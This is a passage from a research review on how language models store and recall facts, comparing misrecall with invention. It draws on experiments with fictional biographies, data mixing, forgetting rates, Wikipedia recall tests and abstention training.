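A model can recognise a person's name without having stored the fact in question. If Anya Briar Forger's biography had left out her employer, a model could recognise her name easily and still have to invent the company. A detector of unfamiliar names would miss that error.

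Ferrando and colleagues also looked for signs that a model was about to answer wrongly. In Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model, the activation of one feature just before the answer predicted errors with an AUROC of 73 per cent. The feature was also active on text about missing information, such as a report that police had not disclosed a man's condition. But like Hron and colleagues' detectors, it was chosen to separate wrong answers from right ones, so it doesn't distinguish misrecall from invention.

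Suslov's second classifier seems to come closer, because it sorts answers into reliable, questionable and "no training evidence". It used activations from both the question and the answer, and scored 74 to 76 per cent on macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and weights each category equally. A classifier that used only the text scored 53 per cent.

However, the test contained almost no misrecall. Of 800 answers about people from training, 798 matched the reference answer, so the questionable category contained only two failed answers, plus 400 questions that mixed people from training with held-out people. A high score shows that the classifier could detect something about exposure, but not that it could detect a failure to produce a stored fact.

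Simhi and colleagues studied such failures more directly, although they had to infer what each model had stored. They gave three existing models with 7 to 9 billion parameters a few example questions with answers, followed by a trivia question, and collected six answers from each model. They assumed that a model had stored the answer if all six were right and that it had not if all six were wrong. Fewer than 6 per cent of questions fell in between.

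After a change to the prompt, such as an added instruction to be truthful or wording that imitated a hesitant user, the models wrongly answered 4 to 14 per cent of the questions they had previously always answered correctly. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had given the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but answered "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful.

To check their labels, the researchers tried to correct both kinds of error by steering the model's activations:

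new activations = old activations + α × (average for correct answers − average for wrong answers)

The researchers calculated a separate steering direction for each kind of error and applied it to 48 attention heads, with a number α setting the strength. On one set of trivia questions, steering corrected 13 to 21 per cent of the errors the model made despite knowing the answer, and 5 to 7 per cent of those it made without knowing it. Since a general push towards correct answers doesn't supply a fact the model lacks, the researchers take the difference as evidence that their labels are sound.

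The labels separate facts that the model can easily recall from facts that it can't. The first group contains only questions that the model had just answered correctly six times, so the right answers were probably easy to recall. But the second group may include facts that the model has stored but can't produce in response to any of these prompts, like most of those in the one-biography model.

Simhi and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate errors made despite knowledge from correct answers. When they trained it on one type of prompt and tested it on another, it did almost as well as a classifier trained on the second type, so these errors seem to have something in common across prompt types. This result doesn't show whether the same signal would separate them from errors made without knowledge.

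Facts related to the right answer might provide another clue. *Contrastive Projection*, which compared Nikola Tesla with a made-up inventor, also asked Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, for the heights of two mountains. The model gave 3,724 metres for Mount Cook, a real mountain in New Zealand, and about 2,800 metres for Mount Silverhorn, a fictional one that the prompt placed in the same range. It was about equally uncertain in both cases, but contrasting its activations for the two mountains produced words such as "volcano" and "climbers" for Mount Cook and only numbers for Mount Silverhorn.

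The same pattern appeared with scientists when the real and made-up names had the same number of tokens, so name length doesn't explain it. But the evidence is a few hand-picked pairs, and the paper assumes that the made-up names were new to the model. The model also recalled the real facts correctly in these examples. Detecting misrecall would require related facts to come up even when the model's answer was wrong.

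### Training a model to act on unfamiliarity

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that fine-tuning a model on questions it can't answer teaches it a default response to unfamiliar questions. Because the model has no stored facts to help with those training questions, the easiest way to reduce its loss is to learn which answers usually go with them.

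They tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. The correct answers to familiar training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while those to unfamiliar ones were always B or C. On new questions, the model divided its probability more evenly between B and C as the questions became less familiar. For open-ended trivia, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", and the model then abstained more often on unfamiliar test questions. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels without regard to familiarity, abstention no longer depended on familiarity.

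Kang and colleagues found the same effect with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its answers. A right answer scored 2 points and a wrong one −3, so a blind guess among four choices scored −1.75 on average. One rule also gave −3 for abstaining, which made even a blind guess the better option. The other gave zero for abstaining, so guessing was better only when the chance of being right exceeded 60 per cent. As questions became less familiar, models trained with the first rule guessed, while those trained with the second abstained.

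This method does not distinguish misrecall from invention either. For the trivia questions, Kang and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by how many of 12 sampled answers were wrong. The training therefore also teaches a model to say "I don't know" about facts it has stored but can't extract.

When the people are fictional, researchers can base the labels on what they taught the model. In *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024) used fictional people in a method called Prereq-Tune. They first trained one set of LoRA parameters on facts about these people, then froze it and trained a second set to write their biographies. Because the model already had the facts, it could learn to write the biographies without learning to make facts up. Finally, they removed the first set and asked the model to write about real people.

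They also gave the model different facts about the same fictional person at different times. One set of parameters might contain only Avery Linwood's birth year and another only her birthplace. The model had to write a biography that matched whichever set was in use, which trains it to base its answer on what it has stored. The table compares methods on biographies of 183 real people, using Llama 3 8B.

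| Fine-tuning data | Correct claims (%) | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 32.7 | 20.8 |
| Real people the model knew or who were popular | 41.2 | 15.4 |
| Fictional people, without teaching the facts first | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Fictional people, after teaching the facts first | 45.3 | 16.0 |

Just leaving out unfamiliar people brings most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, as the second row shows. Some of the gain in the last row may also come from writing less, although Prereq-Tune still did best when Liu and colleagues compared methods at various numbers of claims.

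A separate test shows that the model did learn to use stored facts. The researchers prepared two sets of parameters with conflicting facts about fictional people who had not appeared in the earlier training. In one set, Mira Telka was an astrophysicist, and in the other she was an architect. The model's answers matched the set in place about 95 per cent of the time. With neither set in place, it did no better than a model never trained on fictional people.

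Liu and colleagues then taught the model to say "I don't know" about fictional facts they had left out of the first stage. On real questions, it abstained on 85.6 per cent of those it did not know and 33.6 per cent of those it knew. If the two kinds of question were equally common, more than a quarter of its abstentions would be on questions it knew. Training on real questions sorted by whether the model knew the answer gave almost the same results (85.3 and 35.5 per cent), so the better control that fictional facts allow made little difference to abstention.

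### What would separate the two errors

A direct test would compare wrong answers about people whose names are equally familiar to the model. Researchers could write biographies of fictional people and leave one randomly chosen attribute out of each. A wrong answer about the missing attribute would be an invention. A wrong answer about an included attribute would be misrecall if the model could still complete a biography sentence with the right value. A classifier would then have to tell the two kinds of error apart for people it had not been trained on, among answers the model gave with similar confidence.

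The result would probably depend on why recall failed. In Simhi and colleagues' experiment, a small change to the prompt was enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one, so the question may still activate the stored fact. The one-biography model is a harder case because it had hardly linked people's employers to their names. A question that gives only the name might therefore produce the same activations as a question about a fact the model never stored. Researchers would have to give the model the rest of the biography to find out that it had stored the employer.

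## Do the findings survive when fictional facts are mixed into ordinary text?

Many of the results come from models trained almost entirely on fictional biographies. Such a corpus differs from ordinary training text in at least five ways, and each could distort a different result.

| Pure biography corpora | Ordinary text | What the difference could distort |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attributes | Names, nationalities and birthplaces go together | Invention, because guesses about unknown people are right more often |
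| Uniform format | Many styles and languages | Extraction, because the model may link facts to features of one format |
| Hundreds of exposures to each fact | Few exposures to many facts | Capacity, because the estimate of two bits per parameter assumes 1,000 exposures |
| No competing text | Long stretches of unrelated text between exposures | Storage and forgetting |
| Small models, often with 44 to 124 million parameters | Models with billions of parameters | The size of almost every effect |

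Format matters even among biography corpora. Zucchet and colleagues found that shuffling the sentences in their biographies was critical, and that the model also needed some variety in wording. Ordinary text also contains contradictions, unlike bioS. Pham and colleagues imitated this by writing a second biography, with one attribute changed, for 1,000 of their 2,000 fictional people. A model trained on both versions could give the false value without misremembering anything.

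Since 2024, several groups have mixed fictional facts into ordinary text. Their experiments usually relax several of the five conditions at once, so it is not always clear which change affected the results.

### Gains and losses after each exposure

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed the pretraining of the open model OLMo, in versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They started from copies saved after roughly 170 billion, 500 billion or 1.5 trillion tokens of training. They used GPT-4 to write 120 passages about made-up entities, such as a future government of Mars, and added these to the training text. Some passages appeared once, some appeared ten times in identical form, and some appeared ten times in different wordings. The repeats were 100 training steps apart, with ordinary text in between.

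After every training step, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the correct ending of three kinds of sentence: those taken directly from the passage, those that reworded it, and those that combined facts from several of its sentences. The probability jumped after each exposure and then declined until the next one. It rose most for the original sentences and least for those that combined facts. The larger model gained more from each exposure, but models that had already trained on more text gained no more than those that had trained on less.

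Forgetting followed a simple pattern:

share of the gain lost between steps t₁ and t₂ ≈ a × log(t₂/t₁)

Steps are counted from the peak in probability shortly after the last exposure, and *a* measures how fast the model forgets. The model therefore loses as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000.

Identical copies produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases, but the model forgot them faster, and after 2,000 steps the gains were about equal. Paraphrases slowed forgetting only slightly. In the 7-billion-parameter model from the middle stage, the forgetting rate a for reworded sentences was 0.25 after identical copies and 0.23 after paraphrases. At the latest stage it was 0.21 in both cases, and for sentences that combined facts, the model forgot more slowly after identical copies (0.16 compared with 0.19).

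If a model loses everything it gained from one exposure to a fact before the next, the gains can't add up, however long training continues. Chang and colleagues use "learnability threshold" for the longest interval between exposures that still lets gains add up, and suggest it explains why models fail to learn obscure facts. They estimated the threshold by extending the fitted lines beyond the period they had measured, and warn that the real one may differ and probably varies between kinds of fact.

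The experiment provides little evidence about the plateau that Zucchet and colleagues observed, because even the earliest models had trained on 170 billion tokens and had probably passed it. The earliest 1-billion-parameter model, however, learned more erratically than the others. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain amount of pretraining before it can learn facts steadily, and that smaller models may need more.

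### How many copies leave a trace?

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) controlled how often models saw particular texts throughout pretraining. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 100 or 500 billion tokens of English text, mostly from the web. They inserted biographies of fictional people, book passages, test questions and other texts at random points, each 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. All the copies together made up only 0.08 per cent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 per cent of the larger one. They also trained matching models without these texts.

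The table shows how well a model's loss distinguishes biographies in its training data from biographies of people left out of it. The figures are AUROC scores, where 50 per cent is no better than guessing, for the models trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies of the biography | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 54% |
| 4 | 56% | 65% |
| 16 | 70% | 90% |
| 64 | 93% | 100% |
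| 256 | 100% | 100% |

One copy left almost no trace in either model. The larger model needed fewer copies, which agrees with what Chang and colleagues found about model size. Because these scores are for whole biographies, they may partly reflect memory for wording, and they don't show which facts the model stored.

Memory also depended on how the copies were spread through training. With the same number of copies, a model trained on 500 billion tokens remembered the texts less well than one trained on 100 billion, where the copies were closer together. In another set of runs, Wei and colleagues inserted the texts during only one part of training. A model that saw them only in the first quarter had not retained them by the end, while one that saw them only in the last quarter remembered more than one that saw them throughout.

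Wei and colleagues' intermediate models learned the inserted texts while they were appearing, then forgot them once the texts stopped. Zucchet and colleagues' model also retained little from early exposures, but this was because its recall circuit had not yet formed.

So many kinds of text planted in one run could interfere with each other. Wei and colleagues checked this by training three more models, each with texts for only one area of research (copyright, privacy or contaminated tests), and got closely matching results. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also combines many experiments in single pretraining runs, including one that uses Chang and colleagues' fictional passages.

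### Why small models may learn almost nothing

When Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies alone, the amount the models stored grew in proportion to their size. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that this no longer holds when most of the training text comes from the web. They trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on a mix of bioS-style biographies and web text, then tested storage by having the models complete biography sentences.

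A model with 70 million parameters stored almost nothing about 320,000 people when biographies made up 25 per cent or less of its training tokens. Above 30 per cent, its accuracy climbed steadily. The accuracy of a 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million people rose from almost zero at 30 per cent biographies to 80 per cent at 40 per cent biographies. Accuracy also jumped in this way as models grew while the share of biographies stayed fixed.

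Longer training did not remove the threshold. Using a mix with 20 per cent biographies, the researchers trained the smaller model 16 times as long and the larger one four times as long. Accuracy stayed near zero even though the models had seen each biography hundreds of times or more.

Gu and colleagues explain this as a competition for capacity. They assume that a well-trained model divides its capacity between web text and biographies in whatever way gives the lowest average loss, much as someone packing a knapsack would choose the items worth most for their weight. Each extra bit of capacity used for web text lowers the loss by less than the one before, because the most useful patterns come first. Each extra bit used for biographies helps equally, because every person is equally common and takes equally many bits to store. In simplified form, storing biographies is worthwhile only if:

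r × b > (1 − r) × w(M)

Here r is the share of tokens that come from biographies, and b is how much an extra bit of capacity lowers the loss on them. The last term, w(M), is how much the last bit lowers the loss on web text if the model uses its whole capacity M for it. If the web loss falls as a power of capacity with exponent α, the smallest workable share follows from:

r/(1 − r) ∝ 1/M^(1 + α)

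For example, if α were 0.3, doubling a model's capacity would reduce the required ratio of biographies to web text by a factor of about 2.5.

The change is abrupt because, past the threshold, every additional bit is worth more when used for biographies, so all further capacity goes to them until the model has stored everyone. If the attributes carry as much information as those in bioS, describing 320,000 people takes about 15 million bits. By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, a 70-million-parameter model can hold about 140 million bits, so a model of that size at the threshold would need only about a tenth more capacity to go from storing nobody to storing everyone.

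Gu and colleagues confirmed the predicted relationship between model size and the required share, both for biographies and for real facts from Wikipedia. But the theory describes an ideal model at the end of training, so it doesn't predict how long training takes. Training took a very long time when the share was just above the threshold. As the researchers lowered the share of biographies, r, the number of steps needed to reach 40 per cent accuracy rose at first in proportion to 1/r, then much faster.

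Gu and colleagues found that models memorised significantly more biographies when trained on only a random subset of the people. The share of biographies in the training text stayed the same, so each remaining person appeared more often. Ye and colleagues found a similar result with a selection from Wikipedia.

It also helps explain why Wei and colleagues' models could learn biographies from inserted texts that made up less than a thousandth of the corpus. Learning depends on how often each fact appears and on the size of the model. At the smallest share that gave steady learning in Gu and colleagues' 70-million-parameter model, each biography appeared roughly ten times per billion tokens. In the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model trained on 100 billion tokens, 16 copies of a biography, or about one every 6 billion tokens, were enough for almost perfect recall when the prompt included the rest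 of the biography.

Findings differ on whether batch size matters. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, the model gained more from each exposure but forgot much faster, and the estimated learnability threshold, measured in tokens, became dozens of times smaller. Gu and colleagues got similar results across batch sizes of 256, 512 and 1,024. The findings may differ because Chang and colleagues changed the batch size partway through training, and by a larger factor.

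### Remembering the text without being able to use the fact

The Hubble models reproduce the central result of Allen-Zhu and Li's one-biography experiment. Wei and colleagues asked for a fictional person's details in several ways. After training on 16 identical copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model was nearly always right when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but much less accurate when it contained only the name. Given only the name and nationality, the models also tended to do worse on attributes that came later in the biography, which would be expected if they had linked those attributes partly to the preceding sentences.

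Wei and colleagues trained two more models on paraphrases of the biographies instead of identical copies. This knowledge augmentation helped, but less clearly than in corpora made up only of biographies. When there were many copies, the larger model became more accurate when given only a name. But when it had to choose a missing detail given the rest of the biography, its accuracy was 89 per cent, compared with 100 per cent after training on identical copies. The 1-billion-parameter model could not produce the details from names alone even after training on paraphrases. Unlike Allen-Zhu and Li, Wei and colleagues did not fine-tune the models on questions first, so some of these failures may come from the form of the prompt. For example, when asked for a person's identification number, the models often continued with a general statement instead of a number.

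Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) tested the same distinction in *FictionalQA* (ICLR 2026), using more natural documents about 100 made-up events. For each event, GPT-4o outlined people, places and other details, then turned the outline into news articles, blog posts, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries and corporate documents. It also wrote questions about the documents, and the researchers tested models only on questions that GPT-4o could not answer without seeing the documents.

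The researchers continued training existing Llama and Gemma models on a mix in which 5 per cent of the examples were fictional documents and the rest were web text. At first, the models got better at predicting both the training documents and other documents about the same events. Later, they began to reproduce the training documents word for word, and their predictions of the other documents got worse. When 50 or 100 per cent of the examples were fictional, the researchers saw only verbatim memorisation.

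Training on the outlines, which are plain lists of facts, instead of the documents improved answers to questions the least. The model still memorised the outlines, with its loss on them falling close to zero. Some of the difference may be because there were far fewer outlines than documents, so the model saw each one more often.

A change of language can almost completely prevent a model from extracting a fact it has learned. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) inserted 2,048 fictional facts (for example, that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks) into the pretraining data of models with 360 million and 7 billion parameters. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of two languages, in varied short documents. In tests with one language, accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled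 off at around 1,000, which is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's results.

When the smaller English–Arabic model was asked about a fact in one language, an exposure to that fact in the other language counted only 0.9 per cent as much as an exposure in the language of the question. In the larger model, it counted 5.9 per cent as much. Differences in grammar can't fully explain this, because the researchers found no transfer even between two copies of English that used separate sets of tokens. When they tied half of each token's internal representation to that of its counterpart in the other copy, transfer rose to 82.7 per cent. A model may therefore have stored a fact well in Arabic and still give a wrong answer in English that looks like an invention.

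### Did anyone test people the model had never seen?

None of these studies repeated Zucchet and colleagues' test of how confidently a model gives wrong answers about people left out of its training data. Chang and colleagues and Gu and colleagues tested only facts that appeared in training, so their results are about storage and forgetting. The other three groups left some fictional people, events or facts out of training, but used them mainly for comparison.

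Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about two-thirds of their fictional events and gave it multiple-choice questions about all of them. Its accuracy rose from 31.9 to 45.3 per cent on events in the training data, and from 30.5 to 43.4 per cent on the rest. Almost none of the improvement can therefore have come from remembering particular events.

Some questions were easy to guess. For example, only one of the four options for who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper" phenomenon was a person's name. The model may also have learned what kind of answer such questions usually have, and the researchers suspect that documents about different events overlapped more than intended. Their comparison shows that a rise in multiple-choice scores can be misleading unless it is checked against facts the model never saw.

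Gaber and colleagues had a similar problem when they wrote facts about people with common names. In English, a model that had never seen these facts scored about 60 per cent on four-option questions, compared with 34 per cent on their main set of mostly artificial names. They suspect that facts about real people with the same names, or badly made questions, raised the score.

Multiple-choice questions also can't show whether a model would invent an answer on its own, because they supply the answers and require the model to choose one. They are an imperfect test of recall too. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that the abilities to recognise a fact and to recall it emerge at different points in training.

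Wei and colleagues came closest to testing models on held-out people. Many of their fictional biographies never appeared in training, and the models trained on other biographies predicted these unseen ones better than the matching models did. This is compatible with the finding by Zucchet and colleagues that a model got worse at predicting held-out people as it learned about individuals, because Wei and colleagues measured the loss on the whole text, including the fixed sentences that every biography shares. A model could get much better at predicting those sentences while becoming overconfident about a birthplace.

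The fictional people's biographies follow real patterns, with names, birthplaces and universities that fit each person's nationality. Even models trained without any of the biographies could sometimes give the right nationality from a name alone. The no-knowledge baseline for held-out people would have to account for these patterns. Since the models and data are public, other researchers could compare the loss on each attribute with such a baseline.

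Training on fictional facts may itself affect how a model treats unknown names. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) examined models trained on confident documents about things that do not exist. It measured the probability that a model gave to "real" rather than "fictional" for 96 entities, some real and some made up. After one form of this training, the gap between the average for real entities and the average for made-up ones fell from 0.938 to 0.620. The average for real entities stayed at about 0.95, so the average for made-up ones must have risen to about 0.33. An experiment that adds fictional people to the training data and then asks about held-out ones could therefore raise the rate of invention it is meant to measure.

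### Which earlier findings hold up?

| Earlier finding | When mixed with ordinary text |
|---|---|
| Models can store facts from unvaried text but fail to produce them from a name alone | Reproduced by Wei and colleagues |
| Rewording makes facts easier to extract | Partly reproduced: it helped the larger Hubble model, but the smaller one still failed to produce details from names alone |
| Storage grows in proportion to model size | Changed: Gu and colleagues found abrupt thresholds |
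| Models need hundreds of exposures to store a fact reliably | Changed: 16 copies can be enough for a large model, while hundreds may not be enough for a small one |
| Further training on new people makes old facts collapse quickly | Changed: Chang and colleagues and Wei and colleagues saw gradual forgetting, but the later text was ordinary text, not facts about new people |
| Knowledge of individuals appears only after a plateau | Not tested directly |
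| Models become overconfident about held-out people as they learn about others | Not tested |
| Models fail to reverse facts they have stored | Not tested |
| The monofact rate predicts false statements | Not tested |

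## Do models trained on uncontrolled data show the same pattern?

Calderon and colleagues looked for the gap between storage and extraction in 13 existing models, using about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Two of the strongest models they tested, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5, had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts by the study's test. But when these models had to answer without reasoning first, there were 26 to 34 per cent of all the facts that they had stored but failed to recall. That would make most of their failures on the Wikipedia facts misrecall rather than invention.

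Each fact comes from the opening of a Wikipedia article. One article describes Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. In the storage test, the model gets the passage up to Paterson's name and has to continue it or answer a question about him. In the recall test, it answers four questions without the passage. Two are about who the bassist was, one in the article's terms and one in everyday language, and the other two are about which band he formed. The model counts as recalling the fact only if it gets each question right in more than half of its gradable answers.

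The table shows percentages of all the facts for five of the models. Gemma 3 is a family of open models from Google with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

| Model | Stored | Stored, but not recalled without reasoning | Stored, but not recalled even with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 25.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 33.7 | 12.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 40.2 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 32.5 | 28.9 |
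| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 13.5 | 13.0 |

Larger Gemma models store far more facts, but the share that they store and can't recall grows as well.

### The parallel with fictional biographies

The Wikipedia passage helps a model the way the rest of Anya Briar Forger's biography helped Allen-Zhu and Li's one-biography model. Without that help, GPT-5 fails on about a third of the facts, while the one-biography model got almost every employer wrong. GPT-5 probably does better because the web describes most subjects of Wikipedia articles in several ways.

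The gap between storing facts and recalling them is widest for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the articles and 94.5 per cent of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 84.6 per cent from the first group and 63.3 per cent from the second. Its poor answers about obscure subjects therefore come more from failed recall than from limited capacity, which researchers have usually blamed. Popular subjects probably appear in more wordings, which helped extraction in the fictional corpora, but they also appear more often, and page views can't separate the two effects.

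Rewording the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. This doesn't contradict the fictional experiments, which varied the wording of the training text.

GPT-5 did recall fewer of its stored facts when the questions reversed the order of the article (74 per cent) than when they followed it (82.9 per cent). But reversed questions were no harder when the models could choose from four answers. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the link in both directions but struggle to recall it in one. The multiple-choice result doesn't show that the reverse is stored, because the options include the answer. When asked about Paterson's band, a model that has stored only who Love and Money's bassist was can see "Love and Money" among the options and recall the bassist from the band's name.

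### Are the facts really stored?

The storage test may overstate what a model has stored, because the passage could help the model guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they used to select the facts, to reject any answer that the passage gave away, such as the country of an airline based in Johannesburg. Only 36 per cent of the candidates then passed three further checks.

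The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, gives a rough idea of how much guessing remains. It passed the storage test on 14.3 per cent of the facts but recalled only 0.9 per cent without reasoning. It may have stored the facts it passed on but didn't recall in a form it couldn't use, or it may have guessed them from the passage. If guessing also accounted for 14 points of GPT-5's storage score, about 19 of its 34 points of recall failure would remain. But GPT-5 is probably better at guessing. Passages about fictional people would make a useful control, since a model could complete them only by guessing.

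Calderon and colleagues also assume that the models were trained on these articles. This is very likely for Wikipedia as a whole, but not for every fact. For example, one question is about which institution borrowed a fossil called Apex in December 2024, but GPT-5's training data ends in October 2024, according to Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) in *KGHaluBench*.

These Wikipedia facts are also unusually easy for a model to store, because many websites copy the encyclopedia and the facts come from the most prominent part of each article. The subjects of even the least-viewed articles are probably better covered than an engraver who appears in a single museum catalogue, so we can't apply the 95 per cent figure to her.

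The recall test, by contrast, is strict, because a model that names the bassist correctly in both wordings but can't name the band counts as failing to recall the fact. This is misrecall only if a statement and its reversal are one fact, a question the reversal curse also raises. If they are two facts, only the questions in the original order count, and GPT-5 fails on 17 per cent of the facts it has stored instead of about 35 per cent.

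Other choices made less difference. When the researchers raised the pass mark from 50 to 99 per cent, the strongest models still stored nearly all the facts, and recall failures accounted for even more of their errors. Two grading models agreed on 98.2 per cent of a sample of 4,160 answers. The researchers also reviewed 237 facts for which four leading models had all failed the same question, and removed 43 because the questions were faulty.

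### Right answers that a model never gives

Another way to look for stored facts is to examine a model's activations. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on authors, spouses, record labels and manufacturers. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if the model had not produced it.

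They then scored every answer in several ways. Some scores used only the model's output, such as the probability of giving the answer or of calling it true when asked. Another came from a probe that they had trained on other questions to recognise correct answers from the activations. For each kind of score, they measured:

knowledge of a fact = pairs with the correct answer ranked higher / all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer

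For example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The model gave a probability of 76 per cent to BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. Two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones made eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The model's probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three of these pairs, while the probe did so in all eight.

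On average, the probe's score was 40 per cent higher than the best score based on output. It was 57 per cent higher for Gemma but only 14 per cent higher for Llama. On 7.2 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never gave a correct answer in 1,000 attempts and assigned the reference answer a probability below 1 per cent.

These look like extreme cases of misrecall, but recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. The probe uses the question and a proposed answer together, so it may rely on a fact stored in the other direction, such as which books an author wrote. Some correct answers will also come first by luck, especially when the 1,000 attempts produced only a few different wrong answers.

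### How reasoning helps recall

Calderon and colleagues found that in models trained to reason, such as GPT-5, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts the models had stored but could not recall directly, compared with less than 20 per cent of the facts they had not stored. Reasoning helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for facts from the least-viewed articles and by 11.3 points for facts from the most-viewed ones. It also cut GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

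The models trained to reason also gave correct answers more consistently. Reasoning may make answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right, but greater variety can't explain the gain in consistency. The Gemma 3 models, which reasoned only because they were prompted to, were right at least once on more questions but became less consistent.

The difference between stored and unstored facts suggests that reasoning helps a model retrieve an answer, though it may also help the model work one out. In an example from Calderon and colleagues, a model that has not stored where Oasis first performed might guess the Boardwalk because it recalls that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk, a club there, put on new groups. The original passage could prompt the same guess, and the storage test would then wrongly count the fact as stored. The researchers consider retrieval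 the simpler explanation because none of their questions requires several steps.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied how reasoning helps with such questions by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length. This raised accuracy from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on a set of difficult questions. A single repetition helped less, so some of the benefit comes from extra computation alone. The benefit on these questions peaked at about 2,000 tokens and never matched that of real reasoning.

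The content of the reasoning also matters. The researchers took the related facts the model had written while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with reasoning switched off. The model did better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. For instance, it gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it had to answer immediately, but answered correctly when given a list of the first nine.

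However, the model can get these intermediate facts wrong. On the difficult questions, 41.4 per cent of its final answers were right when all intermediate facts were correct, compared with 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. On an easier set, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent. Harder questions produce more errors in both the intermediate facts and the final answers, which explains part of the gap. A difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question, although chance variation could account for some of it. An invented detail may therefore lead a model to misremember a fact it has stored.

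Models don't always make full use of reasoning when recalling facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tests four reasoning models and finds that they recall facts better when explicitly told to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics. Reinforcement learning can also improve their recall.

### Not knowing the subject or not knowing the details

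Tests of facts that models have probably stored can't show how often models invent answers about unfamiliar subjects. Robertson and colleagues drew people and things at random from Wikidata, so many were obscure. They asked 25 models for an overview of about 200 words on each subject, including three details such as a person's occupation, birthplace and children. They told the models to say they couldn't answer if they didn't know the subject well enough.

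The researchers' software first compares an answer with the subject's Wikipedia description. If the two differ too much, it counts the answer as an entity-level error, meaning the model apparently failed to recognise the subject. The software then checks the three details in the remaining answers.

When they did not abstain, models with 8 to 32 billion parameters made entity-level errors 54.8 per cent of the time, compared with 11.9 per cent for large commercial models. The difference in error rates for details was smaller, at about 52 per cent compared with 27 per cent. Robertson and colleagues infer that large models usually recognise a subject but lack deeper knowledge of it. The Wikipedia results suggest that the models may have stored some of the missing details but failed to recall them. The benchmark can't distinguish missing knowledge from failed recall because it doesn't test what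 a model has stored. It also counts omitted details as errors, even though omitting a detail is different from making one up.

Entity-level errors are closer to invention, but they can include misrecall, as when a model describes a namesake. The software's judgements of these errors also matched human reviewers' judgements only 78 to 79 per cent of the time.

Models that recognise the same number of subjects can differ greatly in how often they make things up. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave suitable overviews of 38.8 per cent of the subjects, but Llama abstained on 31 per cent and made entity-level errors on 30 per cent, while Gemma abstained on 3 per cent and made such errors on 59 per cent. OpenAI's smaller models also differ. GPT-4.1 mini abstained on 0.4 per cent of the questions and made entity-level errors on 21.6 per cent of those it answered, while GPT-5 mini abstained on 49.7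 per cent and made such errors on 7.7 per cent of those it answered. Differences in training are the most likely explanation, though GPT-5 mini may also abstain on subjects it knows.

### A model trained on a known list of articles

*It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several universities, describes models trained entirely on synthetic text about real subjects. The text comes mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Other language models turned each passage into about 100 questions with answers, in varied styles. As with a fictional corpus, the researchers have a list of what the training text was meant to cover.

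They asked their largest model about 500 subjects from the seed list and 600 from other Wikipedia articles, matched for popularity and type. The model has 13 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion for each token. For comparison, they also asked OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses a similar number per token. The table shows how often each model abstained and, when it answered, what percentage of its checkable statements were correct.

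| Subjects | Seed-list model abstained | OLMoE abstained | Seed-list model's statements correct | OLMoE's statements correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the seed list | 19.8 | 0.8 | 81.8 | 82.7 |
| Outside the seed list | 66.8 | 7.2 | 61.7 | 81.1 |
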